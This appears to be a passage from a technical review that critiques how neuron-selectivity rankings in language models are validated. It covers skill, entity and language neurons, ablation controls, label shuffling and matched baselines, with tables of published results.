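In the top nine of RoBERTa-base's 12 layers, Wang and colleagues kept only the 2% of neurons most predictive of a task active and fixed the other 98% at their mean activations. A neuron with a fixed activation adds the same vector to every token, so they merged these neurons into the layers' bias terms. After they trained new prompt vectors for the smaller model, its accuracy on one set of film reviews was 89.3%, compared with 91.8% for the full model. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 76.8% to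 70.0%. They did not try fixing the neurons at zero, so the experiment doesn't show how much the mean activations contributed.

### Entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B

Yona and colleagues ran two causal tests on the top-ranked neurons for 200 popular entities. Of these neurons, 99% were in layers 0 to 5.

The first test suppresses the neuron by multiplying its activation by a factor that falls from 1 to −3, so an activation of 2 ends at −6. Suppressing the Barack Obama neuron lowered a measure of the model's recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. To pass, suppressing a neuron had to substantially reduce recall about its own entity without harming recall about the control entities or making the model break down. D and R would fail because suppressing them does too little, and C would probably fail because its activation would go from 2 to −6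 on every token, whatever the entity. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed.

In the second test, the researchers checked whether the neuron can supply the entity when its name is missing. They replaced the name in a question with "X", set the model's internal vector at that token to an average over many entities, and then set the neuron to a scaled version of its value for the missing entity. They counted the model as correct if the first token of the right answer was among its five most likely predictions.

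There were 262 questions for the 131 passing neurons, and the model answered 109 correctly when given the real name. Activating the right neuron restored the correct answer on 63.3% of those 109. Using the average vector alone restored 1.8%, as did activating a neuron that belonged to a different entity.

A list made up mostly of neurons like R and C could not produce these results. But the 63.3% is probably somewhat too high because, as the researchers acknowledge, they tried nine scales between 1 and 200 for each entity and kept the best. The comparison with the wrong neuron is fair only if they also kept the best of the nine scales for that neuron. The figure also leaves out the 69 neurons that failed the first test.

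The paper's appendix lists every neuron with its layer and result, which makes it possible to count the passes by layer:

| Layer | Top-ranked neurons | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 59 | 41 | 18 |
| 2 | 62 | 43 | 19 |
| 3 | 35 | 26 | 9 |
| 4 | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 22 and 27 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All 16 neurons in layer 0 failed, while 72% of those in layers 1 to 5 passed. If the layer made no difference, the chance of all 16 failing would be less than one in ten million.

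Nobody has shown that low variance caused these failures. It is a possible cause because the entity-cell score favours early neurons whose activations barely differ between the two prompts about an entity. Testing this would require the mean and standard deviation behind each score.

There are at least two other explanations. The automated check may take a neuron's layer into account, since the paper lists "early-layer localization" among its criteria. It doesn't give the range of layers it accepts, and if that range starts at layer 1, every neuron in layer 0 fails automatically. The names could also be responsible, because many of the 16 end in an ordinary word, like "Back to the Future", "Doctor Who" and "The Band", and their neurons may respond to that word instead of the entity.

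A neuron in layer 0 can affect what a model recalls. In Qwen3-8B, the top neuron for London is in layer 0, and suppressing it strongly reduced the model's recall of facts about London.

A neuron can also pass the test for one entity and fail it for another. The neuron that "Troy" and "Helen of Troy" share passed the test for Troy but failed it for Helen.

The ranking also produced a top neuron for all 200 entities in models from other families, but far fewer of them passed:

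| Model | Passed suppression | Of those, also passed the missing-name test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

Yona and colleagues do not report how many randomly chosen neurons would pass the suppression test, so the 33 to 40 passes out of 200 are hard to interpret.

### Skill neurons and the class selectivity index

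Wang and colleagues tested whether neurons that rank highly on their predictivity score matter more than those that rank highly on the class selectivity index. On each of seven tasks, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to more and more neurons, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracked the model's accuracy.

Noise in the most predictive neurons did much more damage than noise in random ones, but noise in the neurons with the highest selectivity index did not. Morcos and colleagues had already found that units with a high index in image classifiers were no more important than others.

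The index favours rarely firing neurons, which would explain this result, but Wang and colleagues did not report how often the top-ranked neurons fired. The index is also unreliable when activations can be negative, as they can in RoBERTa, which uses GELU.

Adding noise also differs from ablation because it makes a dead neuron like D active, and noise of 0.1 is a hundred times C's usual variation. D and C could therefore look more important in this test than if the researchers had set them to their means.

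### Language neurons

To test LAPE, Tang and colleagues set 1% of the neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 to zero and measured perplexity on a million tokens per language. Zeroing the neurons LAPE selected for a language mainly harmed performance in that language. Zeroing those selected by the variant based on mean activations also harmed other languages. For example, zeroing its Indonesian neurons harmed Spanish. Zeroing random neurons produced no clear pattern by language.

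They also had GPT-4 grade answers from the 70-billion-parameter version on a scale from 1 to 10. Switching off the Chinese neurons cut the average grade for Chinese from 4.30 to 2.46, while switching off another language's neurons never lowered it below 3.2. The French neurons were less distinct, since switching them off cut the grade for French from 4.19 to 2.50, and switching off the Spanish neurons cut it almost as much, to 2.57.

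A later audit was much less favourable to LAPE. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) set neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 to zero and gave the model multiple-choice tests in three languages. They compared the neurons LAPE selected with random sets of the same size and with sets chosen by their own relevance-based method. This method traces the model's output backwards to estimate each neuron's contribution, then selects neurons whose contributions in one language are unusually concentrated in a few texts. The table shows, for each set, how many percentage points the score fell on the test in that set's language.

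| Language | LAPE | Random | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.03 | 3.3 | 11.0 |
| Chinese | 0.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Vietnamese | −1.1 (a gain) | 1.2 | 14.9 |

Removing LAPE's neurons did less damage than removing random ones in all three languages. One likely reason is that the random sets were not matched for activation frequency. A random set includes neurons that are active in all languages, possibly some like C, and setting those to zero can harm performance on any test.

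Scores also had little room to fall, because the intact model scored 34.7% in Chinese and 37.2% in Vietnamese, and guessing would give about 25%. The Vietnamese test has 900 questions, so chance can easily move a score by a point or two.

LAPE did better in the distribution-aware study, which used the same kind of reading test on Llama-3.1-8B in seven languages. Setting LAPE's neurons to their mean on the other languages lowered scores by an average of 2.75 points in their own language and 0.07 in the others. These neurons therefore seem to matter, though less than those selected by the study's own method, for which the drop was 4.94 points.

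The relevance method could also fill its lists with rarely active neurons, because it measures concentration by kurtosis, which divides by the fourth power of the standard deviation. If a neuron contributes to only one of 1,000 texts, its kurtosis is about 1,000, however small the contribution. Setting such neurons to zero would have done almost no damage, so the English and Vietnamese lists must also contain neurons of another kind. Zeroing the Chinese list did only half as much damage as zeroing a random set, as expected if the list contained many rarely active neurons. Le and Li do not report how often their selected neurons are active.

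Where the relevance method had a large effect, the effect was not very specific to one language. Removing the English neurons lowered the model's score by 11.0 points in English and 9.1 in Vietnamese. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the English score by 10.6 points and the Vietnamese score to 22.3%, so the model may have lost the ability to take such tests.

### Rankings that repeat but fail

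Some researchers check a ranking by repeating it on new text. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) show in *Faithfulness to Refusal* that a ranking can pass this check and still be badly wrong. They ranked the rows of a model's weight matrices by several measures of importance. In a gated feed-forward layer, setting a row of the gate or input matrix to zero switches off one neuron, while rows in other matrices control other parts of the model. They then set the 30% of rows ranked least important to zero, which should do little damage if the ranking is good.

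The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Le and Li also used, passes the output score backwards one layer at a time. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The last column shows a control that removes the same number of random rows from each layer.

| Measure of importance | Correlation between rankings from 8 and 128 texts | Perplexity without the bottom 30% | Perplexity, random rows from the same layers |
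|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation size | 0.994 | 139,874 | Not given |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 | 459 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1,301 |

The ranking by activation size was almost identical with 8 and 128 texts, but removing the rows it ranked as unimportant destroyed the model's performance. A selectivity ranking can also be consistent without identifying the neurons that matter, since neurons like C score highly on every new set of prompts.

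Removing the rows that the relevance ranking marked as unimportant did more damage than removing random rows from the same layers. The ranking's advantage over activation size therefore came from choosing the right layers, not the right rows within them. Integrated gradients did much better than its own random control.

Eswar and colleagues also removed the 30% of rows ranked most important, and they argue that comparing the two results cancels out any general disruption from zeroing. It cancels out only if the disruption is the same for both sets. Zeroing rows with a large constant output is more disruptive than zeroing rows that are usually near zero, so part of the difference between the results may come from these constant outputs. Setting each row's output to its mean instead of zero would remove that part.

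### Checks that need no ablation

Shuffling the labels shows what scores neurons get by chance, which a researcher can compare with their real scores. In the grid, the researcher can shuffle the ten operation labels among the ten prompts for each country, so that every operation still has one prompt per country, and then score all the neurons again. R fires on one prompt, which always belongs to some operation, so its best baseline z-score is 50,000 with the real labels and after every shuffle. After a shuffle, O's ten high activations scatter over the operations, and its best score typically falls from 2.3 to about 0.8.

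The researcher needs to compare each neuron's score with that neuron's own shuffled scores. If the threshold were the highest shuffled score of any neuron, it would be R's score of 50,000, and no real neuron could pass.

Testing on held-out prompts also catches R. Suppose the researcher ranks neurons using five of the countries and tests the best ones on the other five. If R's single firing is in the first half, R ranks first but never fires in the second. O still averages about 1.0 on the five new prompts for its operation, and that average would typically vary by only 0.13 by chance.

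C passes both checks because its tiny shift is real and occurs on every prompt for the operation. A neuron that responds to prompt length or to the word "capital" would pass as well, unless the held-out prompts also use different wording.

A model with random weights provides another baseline. Wang and colleagues searched for skill neurons in one and reached 62.7% accuracy at telling business news from sports news, where guessing gives 50%. The best neuron in the trained model reached 98.9%. A top score only slightly above the random-weight baseline would be weak evidence that the model had learned anything relevant.

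Comparing top-ranked neurons with matched neurons helps separate selectivity from other properties. For each top-ranked neuron, the researcher picks perhaps twenty others from the same layer with a similar activation frequency and standard deviation on general text, and runs the same tests on them. If the matched neurons do as well as the top-ranked neuron on held-out prompts, its rank probably reflects how often it fires or how little it varies.

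An ablation test of an entity neuron E, which is selective for one country, needs more than a control group of neurons that fire as rarely as E. Most of those neurons are silent on prompts about E's country, so ablating them there changes nothing. A second control group should consist of neurons that are about as active as E on those prompts but also active on prompts about other countries. If ablating one of these neurons harms the answers about E's country as much as ablating E does, E's selectivity has not made it especially important.

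Plots can reveal distorted scores before any of this work. One plot shows each neuron's score against its activation frequency in its best condition, and another shows the score against the standard deviation, both on logarithmic axes. With ten prompts per condition, rarely firing neurons form vertical stripes at 10%, 20% and 30% in the first plot. In the second, neurons like C form a band in which the score doubles each time the standard deviation halves. A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, and plotting software may leave those points out. D and R would then be missing from the plot that should reveal them, so neurons with a value of zero need a separate strip at the edge.
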